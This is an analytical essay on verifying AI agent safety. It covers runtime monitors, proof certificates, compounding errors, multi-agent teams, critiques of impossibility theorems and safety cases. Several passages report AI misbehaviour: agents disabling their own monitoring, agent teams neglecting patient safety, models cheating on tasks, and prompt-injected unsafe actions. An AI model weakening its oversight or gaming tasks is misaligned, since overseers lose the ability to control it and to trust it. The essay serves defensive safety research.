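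The paper also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This may be true if the supervisor has to predict everything the first system could do, but it isn't true of every useful check. For example, the kernel that verifies proofs in Lean is far simpler than the agents that find them.

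### One model, two deployments

A system can also change while its model stays the same. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, tools and user interface) and $C$ is the context, including the users, the task and the people who oversee it. Suppose that two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Tests of the model alone can't show which hospital has the safer system, because the model is identical in both.

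Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks to see whether they measured what matters in deployment. None scored whether a system helps users check its answers, for instance by pointing out what it is unsure about. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the system works.

They then tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding and collected 180 transcripts. Two coders, who didn't know which scaffolding each transcript came from, rated how well the answers supported checking on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every kind of scaffolding. So a developer can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. The study provides little evidence of how large such differences are for more serious failures, because the sample was small,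 GPT-4o is an old model, and the ratings measured helpfulness to a careful user rather than harm.

Model-level tests are still informative. If a model readily explains how to make a weapon, that is a good reason to worry about any system that uses it. But to certify a deployment, someone has to examine the combination of model, scaffolding and context that people will use. They have to examine it again when any of these changes, because a new tool or an edited prompt can matter as much as new weights.

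No verifier can examine all of the context. Suppose an agent proposes to send a tax return to Maria. This is fine if Maria is the user's accountant, but not if someone has secretly replaced her address in the contact list. The model's parameters and output are the same in both cases, so inspecting the model beforehand cannot reveal which case will arise. However, the harness can compare the address with a trusted record just before the message goes out.

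## Can checking each action replace predicting the whole system?

A program can compare Maria's address with a trusted record each time the agent tries to send something, without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. Checks like this make possible many guarantees that nobody can give in advance, because software can stop a forbidden action when the agent attempts it.

Checking each action can replace prediction for rules about what an agent must never do, as long as a program can recognise the forbidden actions. Checking can't make the agent do its job. It can also miss harm that builds up from many permitted actions, whether they come from one agent or from a team of agents that would each behave acceptably alone.

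### A rule about deleting files

Suppose an agent must never delete a file outside its project folder. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine whether every possible agent will ever break this rule. For instance, an agent might run a long calculation and then delete a file outside the folder, so that it breaks the rule only if the calculation ends.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent doesn't need to know whether the calculation ends:

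1. The agent requests an action. If the action isn't a deletion, the monitor lets it through.
2. If it is a deletion, the monitor works out where the file really is. The path "project/../taxes.pdf" starts in the project folder but leads out of it, because the two dots mean "go up one folder".
3. The monitor allows the deletion if the file is inside the folder, and blocks it otherwise.

The agent keeps to the rule whether or not the calculation ends. If it ends, the monitor blocks the deletion that follows, and if it doesn't, the agent never attempts the deletion.

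*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses a similar example, a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk that the computer reads at startup. A monitor can enforce this rule too, by intervening when a forbidden write is about to happen.

The disadvantage is that the monitor may stop an agent partway through a task. If an agent is moving 500 files to an archive and the monitor stops it at the 301st, someone has to finish the move or undo it. Hamlen and colleagues point out that analyzing the program before it runs, where possible, finds the problem before any work has begun.

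### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and the one it is about to take, and that respond to a violation by stopping the program. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. (This is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety".) If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, the rule is a safety property when every unacceptable run $\sigma$ satisfies

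$$\exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma,$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every violation happens by some definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. The folder rule qualifies. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is helpful, but the agent has still deleted it.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
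|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file outside the folder | Yes | The forbidden action is visible |
| Send nothing after reading the password file | Yes | The monitor can remember whether the agent has read the file |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | However long a customer has waited, an answer could still come |
| Don't let a confidential list influence any decision | No | It depends on what the agent would have done if the list had been different |

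The second rule would prevent the password leak described in the previous section, because a monitor with a memory can block a harmless-looking step based on an earlier one. The rule is broader than necessary, since it also blocks messages unrelated to the password.

Adding a deadline to the third rule turns it into a safety property, because the rule is broken once a customer has waited more than an hour. A monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline can pass even if the monitor stops the agent. Schneider suggests a weaker rule for online sales: once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. This prevents the seller from moving on to other business, but the seller can still stop without delivering. A monitor that can also act for the agent, for example by sending an automatic refund, can enforce somewhat more.

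For the fourth rule, suppose an office assistant can read a list of planned redundancies that includes Bilal, and it doesn't book him onto a training course. Whether this reveals anything about the list depends on whether the assistant would have booked him if his name hadn't been on it, and a record of what it did can't show that. But the software around the assistant can hide the list. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, the system omits a secret file whenever a program asks for the contents of the folder. The program can't react to a file it never sees, so nobody has to determine whether it would have.

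Several monitors can also work together. If one enforces the folder rule and another the password rule, an action goes ahead only when both allow it, so the agent obeys both rules. But an agent that does nothing obeys every safety property, so a monitor can guarantee that certain things won't happen, but not that the agent will be useful.

### What the guarantee depends on

The folder rule holds only under certain conditions:

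- Every deletion has to pass through the monitor. If the monitor sees only the agent's tool calls, a request to run "cleanup.py" may hide a hundred deletions. A monitor in the operating system sees each of them, because a script has to ask the operating system to delete a file.
- Someone has to write the rule as a program. "Delete nothing outside this folder" is easy to write, but "delete nothing important" isn't. Even the easy rule needs a complete definition of deletion, since replacing a file with an empty one destroys its contents too.
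- The harm has to show in the action or in what came before it. The monitor will let the agent delete the only copy of someone's thesis if it is in the project folder.
- The agent must not be able to change the monitor, its rule or its record of past actions.

The last condition can fail without an attacker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported two incidents in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

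Many harms depend on what a text means. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter is guaranteed to catch harmful content from every possible language model. This result doesn't affect the folder rule, because the monitor only has to compare a location with a folder.

### Proofs about tool calls

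*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check the steps around a model rather than the model itself. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, along with conditions that must hold before and after it. A small program allows the action only if Lean can verify the conditions. The resulting certificate doesn't establish that the action is wise. Similarly, given a model's judgement of each claim in a medical report, Lean can verify that the documents support exactly 82.3% of the claims, but not that the diagnosis is right.

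In a test on a closed-off file system, this method blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden command patterns. It didn't block any legitimate deletions. The 67% rate was well below the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. The proofs were correct, but the written conditions didn't cover all the unsafe actions. The log of missed actions showed which conditions to extend.

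A check can also fail because the information it relies on is wrong. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to approve a payment after a tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check. The rules allow scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The label may be out of date, and the score may be off by up to 0.10.

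| What may be wrong | Strictest limit | Highest possible score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.46 | Yes |
| The score | 0.60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| The source | 0.52 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.56 | No |

A certificate that covers errors in the score and another that covers errors in the source would both approve the payment, although it could be unsafe if both errors occurred together. In general, let $q$ be the looser limit, $\Delta$ the difference between the limits and $\varepsilon$ the largest possible error in the score. The two certificates then wrongly combine for every score in the range

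$$\big(q - \Delta - \varepsilon,\; \min(q - \varepsilon,\, q - \Delta)\big],$$

which here runs from just above 0.42 to 0.50. Schneider's monitors don't have this problem because each of them examines the real action. Here each certificate covers one part of the record and assumes that the other part is correct.

Delattre and colleagues' remedy is to check every source the record might have come from, combined with the worst possible score for each. If any combination breaks the rule, a person decides. On one set of real payment data, their exact method could still approve 57% of decisions automatically. None of its approvals was unsafe as long as the errors stayed within the assumed limits, but scores for the same card drifted by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds. Allowing the system to use progressively older records raised the overall rate of unsafe approvals from 1.8% to 7.1%. Delattre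 and colleagues haven't measured how often real agents receive records with the wrong source, and their certificate covers only individual decisions, not sequences of them.

Separate certificates can combine if each states how much error it tolerates from the steps before it. Koomullil gives a formula for a series of processing steps. Let $m_i$ be the largest change in its input that step $i$ can tolerate, and $g_j$ the factor by which step $j$ can magnify a change. The whole series tolerates an initial change of up to

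$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}.$$

Suppose three steps tolerate changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the first step can double a change and the second can triple it. The second step then allows an initial change of $0.4/2 = 0.2$, and the third only $0.3/6 = 0.05$. The whole series therefore tolerates only 0.05, although each step alone tolerates at least six times as much. The formula is useful for numerical steps, but it is hard to measure how much an agent magnifies a misunderstanding.

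### A thousand steps

Even a very reliable agent is likely to make a mistake in a long task. If each step succeeds with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, then 1,000 steps all succeed with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

This is the chance that nothing goes wrong, not the chance that the task succeeds, because an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. If the system catches and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do damage, the probability that no damage occurs is

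$$\big(1 - 0.001\,(1 - c)\big)^{1000}.$$

This is about 90% when $c = 90\%$ and about 99% when $c = 99\%$. Improving the checks can therefore help as much as making the agent ten or a hundred times more reliable.

Checking only the final result can work too, if the check is reliable and failed attempts do no harm, as with a proof in Lean. A method that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But this doesn't help with an agent that sends emails or makes payments, because nobody can take back a failed attempt, so those actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

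All of these figures assume that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that misreads its instructions may make the same mistake at every step, and a false note in its memory can mislead it for weeks. With an average error rate of 0.1% per step, a 1,000-step run contains one mistake on average. If every run contains exactly one, no run is free of mistakes, but if one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest have no mistakes, 99.9% of runs are. Because the average error rate is the same in both cases, we can infer very little from it about how often a whole task goes right.

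Even if errors are not independent, the chance of at least one mistake is at most the number of steps times the error rate per step. At one error per 100,000 steps, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%. The benefit of adding a second check, however, does depend on independence. Two checks that each miss 10% of mistakes will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss the same ones. A second copy of the same model is likely to miss many of the same mistakes as the first.

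*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that a system can pass a safety check at every turn while risk builds up over the whole conversation. It recommends evaluating entire interactions, including what the system writes to its memory. The article offers a framework and no new measurements, but the arithmetic supports its argument, since testing single steps doesn't reveal how mistakes cluster.

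### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

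With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

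The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on patient data less often, so they noticed missed cases less often, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender. A monitor would probably have found nothing to block, because each agent was doing the work the manager had assigned.

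Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one. Someone who cared more about cost might disagree, but missing a sepsis case was fatal in this task, so their standard seems reasonable.

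Those agents at least shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, and the agents shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. With a shared computing budget, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result using Claude Opus 5, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message one another and 7% for a team whose agents couldn't. This is mostly evidence about coordination rather than safety, but some scenarios involved medical needs, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

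In another setting, several people's agents put together a group order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone sent the request to the agent that finalised it, but that agent had the message in its context before finalising in only 47% to 67% of those runs.

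Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that an agent couldn't check out until it had read all its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference here, although lead agents helped with the computing budget.

The checkout rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense. A monitor can't make an agent consider other people's requests, but it can block the order until the agent has read them. A hospital could likewise refuse to install a sepsis program until someone has tested the finished version on patient data. Both rules require someone to control a point that every agent has to pass through. Agents that belong to different people and meet on the open internet may have no such point.

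## Which safety arguments do the theorems defeat?

A rule about checkouts or deletions covers only one kind of action. Before a company deploys an agent, someone has to argue that the whole system is safe enough for its intended use, and some researchers think the impossibility theorems rule out such an argument.

The theorems defeat arguments that a general verifier or a finite set of tests can guarantee good behaviour in every possible situation, but not arguments that a particular system is unlikely to cause a particular harm. The second kind of argument depends mainly on measurements, which can be weak for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

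### From worst cases to "not solvable"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) objects to treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does when it calls for AI development to stop until someone has solved it. Großmann argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target, that nobody could guarantee a system meets such a target in open-ended use, and that individually aligned systems can still do harm together.

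The theorems support the second of these claims. Großmann cites Agarwal's trilemma and the containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, among others, but concedes that they are "general worst-case results" and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. So "not solvable" means that there is no general guarantee across open-ended conditions. This seems right, but it is much weaker than the title suggests. For example, a company can solve the restricted problem of keeping an agent from deleting files outside one folder. Großmann's practical advice, to keep monitoring AI's effects after deployment and to hold the people who deploy it responsible, would be sensible even if verification were easy.

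In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is that no AI can carry out the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. The argument resembles the halting proof and has the same limitation, because nobody needs to give this order. An agent that followed every other instruction, including one to shut down, would be controllable enough for most purposes. Yampolskiy's survey with Brcic is more moderate and treats probabilistic guarantees as attainable.

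### Do safe systems have measure zero?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to give five independent proofs that alignment through machine learning is impossible. The first is meant to show that safe systems have measure zero among all the systems a neural network could become. This means that a system picked at random from them would have zero probability of being safe, just as a point picked at random on a line has zero probability of being one particular point.

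The proof gives each network a safety margin $M(w)$, where $w$ is its parameters, and counts the network as robustly safe if $M(w) \geq \varepsilon$. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, but also that an arbitrarily small change in them can always push it below $\varepsilon$. Both can't be true of a network whose margin is above $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, continuity guarantees that all networks with sufficiently close parameters also have margins above 0.1, and these networks fill a region with positive volume. The threshold systems in the certification example also show that safe systems needn't have measure zero. They were aligned if $\theta$ was at most 0.05, so a value picked at random between 0 and 1 gives an aligned system 5% of the time.

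Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 simple policies picked at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, whereas we would expect none if such policies had measure zero. Safe settings may be far rarer in a large language model, but developers don't pick settings at random. Training moves towards settings that score well, much as a ball in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point even though that point has no area. Yao has another theorem that training paths miss the safe set, but it assumes as an axiom that the set is thin.

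Another of the five proofs relies on counting functions. With 16 possible inputs and a yes-or-no output for each, there are 65,536 possible functions, and Yao assumes that exactly one is safe. If safety required a particular output for only three inputs, 8,192 would be safe.

### Does it help to allow a small error?

Yao also claims that the barriers remain when we tolerate a few failures. One argument is that if perfectly safe policies have measure zero, so do policies with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that every policy within the limit $\varepsilon$ is also within some smaller limit $\delta$. This is backwards, since a policy that fails 2% of the time meets a limit of 2% but not 1%. The conclusion is false for a system with one adjustable number $\theta$ and an error rate of $|\theta|$. Only $\theta = 0$ is perfect, but every value from −0.01 to 0.01 keeps the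 error rate within 1%, and that interval has positive measure.

The other argument concerns verification. Yao starts with a logical formula in $m$ yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. Verifying perfect safety then means confirming that the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. The argument is correct for perfect safety, but Yao's extension to small errors covers only error limits below $2^{-m}$. If all inputs are equally likely, a single failing input produces an error rate of $2^{-m}$, so such a limit allows no failures.

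Yao thinks that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that this requirement falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact the proof covers that limit only when

$$10^{-9} < 2^{-m},$$

which means that $m$ is at most 29. A system with 29 yes-or-no inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer that tests a million per second can try them all in nine minutes. For more complex systems, this proof no longer applies to the one-in-a-billion limit.

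Deciding exactly whether a system meets such a limit can still be hard, but estimating its error rate is easier. If a system passes three billion independent random tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise failures. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks the first assumption. Yao adds that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for edge cases itself, so the worst case is the right one to study. That is a good reason for caution, but complexity theory can't determine whether a given system has such goals.

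Yao is also right that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster by waiting for it takes millions of observations. Developers can instead stage the disaster in a simulator, but the simulation may not be realistic.

### Conditional guarantees and rare failures

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which Großmann describes as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the effects stay acceptable according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

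Rice's theorem doesn't defeat this approach, because developers can design a system with the proof in mind and refuse to deploy anything they can't verify. Großmann objects that the guarantee holds only if the specification and the world model are good enough, which is a strong assumption in an open environment. For example, a proof that a warehouse robot will always stop before it hits anyone might assume that people move no faster than two metres per second, so it wouldn't cover someone running faster than that. Engineers can model a coding agent's file permissions very accurately, but nobody can model everything the agent may read on the web. The approach therefore suits some parts of the system much better than others.

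A more modest reply to the theorems is that a low failure rate is enough, and Suzuki and colleagues proved that hallucinations can in principle become very rare. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfection, but points out that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses. Some may also spread, for instance if a faulty system copies itself. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second, with one failure per billion decisions, would fail about once every 11.6 days.

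The harm from each of these failures depends on what the system does and on whether anything else stops the failure, though Yao calls them all catastrophic. About 31 leaks of medical records a year would matter far more than 31 badly formatted invoices. This is a good reason to set the limit according to the harm. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly proposes stricter standards of evidence when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse.

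Navaie also mentions the target of one failure in a billion. In commercial aviation, regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that give it a clear meaning for aircraft.

### A safety argument for a coding agent

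A safety argument begins with a main claim about a system, its use, a type of harm and an acceptable level of risk. Its author breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions. The author must also explain why the smaller claims together support the main one.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to read the web and propose changes to the shop's code. The main claim of the safety argument is that the chance of serious damage, such as a leak of customer data, is at most 1% over a trial of 1,000 changes. The agent works on a copy of the code in a closed-off environment, and a person reviews every change before it goes live.

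| Possible claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Our scanner correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless | Defeated | Rice's theorem |
| The agent passed all our tests, so no web page can make it write harmful code | Defeated | A hidden trigger may lie outside the tests |
| A higher test score always means better code | Defeated unless the score and the shop's goals rank all policies identically | The theorem on hackable rewards |
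| The finished code calls only functions that exist | Left open | A compiler can check this in some programming languages |
| The agent can't connect to the live shop | Left open | Software can block the connection |
| At most 0.1% of proposed changes are seriously harmful | Needs measurement | It depends on the agent and on attackers |
| Reviewers catch at least 99% of harmful changes | Needs measurement | It depends on the reviewers and the faults |

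The first claim is false of any scanner. The second, that no web page can make this agent write harmful code, may be true, but the tests can't establish it. The shop needs another reason to believe it or an argument that doesn't depend on it.

The two claims in the middle don't require anyone to predict the agent. The theorem that every model hallucinates applies to the agent, but a compiler can still reject an invented function. Blocking connections takes more care, because a request for a web page can carry information out. The closed-off copy should therefore contain no passwords or customer data, and someone has to inspect it to make sure.

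If the last two claims hold, the expected number of harmful changes that go live during the trial is at most

$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.01.$$

The chance of at least one is therefore no more than 1%, which is what the main claim requires.

The shop can measure both rates. If the agent makes no harmful change in 3,000 realistic test tasks, the shop can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that they miss less than 1% of faults, reviewers would have to catch all of 300 planted ones. The tasks should include web pages with malicious instructions, although a real attacker may write more effective instructions.

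The argument is most likely to fail because the planted faults may be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, which can look convincing. If reviewers catch only 90% of the real mistakes, the limit on the risk rises from 1% to 10%. The shop can reduce this risk by trying each change on a small part of the site first, if the damage is visible and reversible.

### What published safety arguments rest on

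AI companies have begun to publish arguments like this about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A proof that some failing input exists doesn't contradict this conclusion, because the report doesn't claim that the risk is zero.

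According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The post also says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A safety argument that assumed that safeguard was working would have been wrong for a purely practical reason.

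METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its March review used its own measurements of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, results from unreleased tests, outside research and confidential information from Anthropic. Another review covered the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research and development. METR first found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

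METR also based its impression of how readily recent Claude models cheat on tasks partly on its measurements. But capability tests can become too easy to be informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests, and that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research and development at "low" but with less conviction.

This evidence concerns what the models can do and how they behave, and none of it comes from an impossibility theorem. A safety argument based on limited capability becomes weaker as models improve, so a company that relies on one will eventually need better evidence about its safeguards and training, even if nobody proves another theorem.

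Independent reviews like METR's seem to be rare in alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its main claim. The sample was very small, and only one person coded the papers.

### Positive theorems depend on assumptions too

Theorems with encouraging conclusions can also stop applying when their assumptions fail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, the Predictor, that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from developing goals of its own. A guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would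 still raise that risk above a chosen limit.

To get past the guardrail, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect dangerous Predictors to be rare. They group Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. At every stage of training,

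$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C R.$$

The proof is that the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is at most $CR$, so the average over all groups is also at most $CR$. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If $C$ is a million, the limit is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

So the result depends on two numbers, $C$ and $R$, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that $C$ should be small because nothing in the training points towards dangerous Predictors. Researchers could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a failed search wouldn't prove that $R$ is small.

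Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They call the numbers illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. If one blind spot caused all the mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%.

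The paper allows tool use only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, its results enter the Predictor only as information, and it does not train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. New documents must first pass through a step that separates established facts from things people have merely said. The paper does not cover full agents, prompt injection, deliberate misuse by people, or honest mistakes caused by missing data.

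The shop's coding agent doesn't meet these conditions, because it acts on what it reads and its developers probably trained it by rewarding successful actions. The shop could use a Predictor as one check on the agent, but it would need a separate safety argument for the combination.
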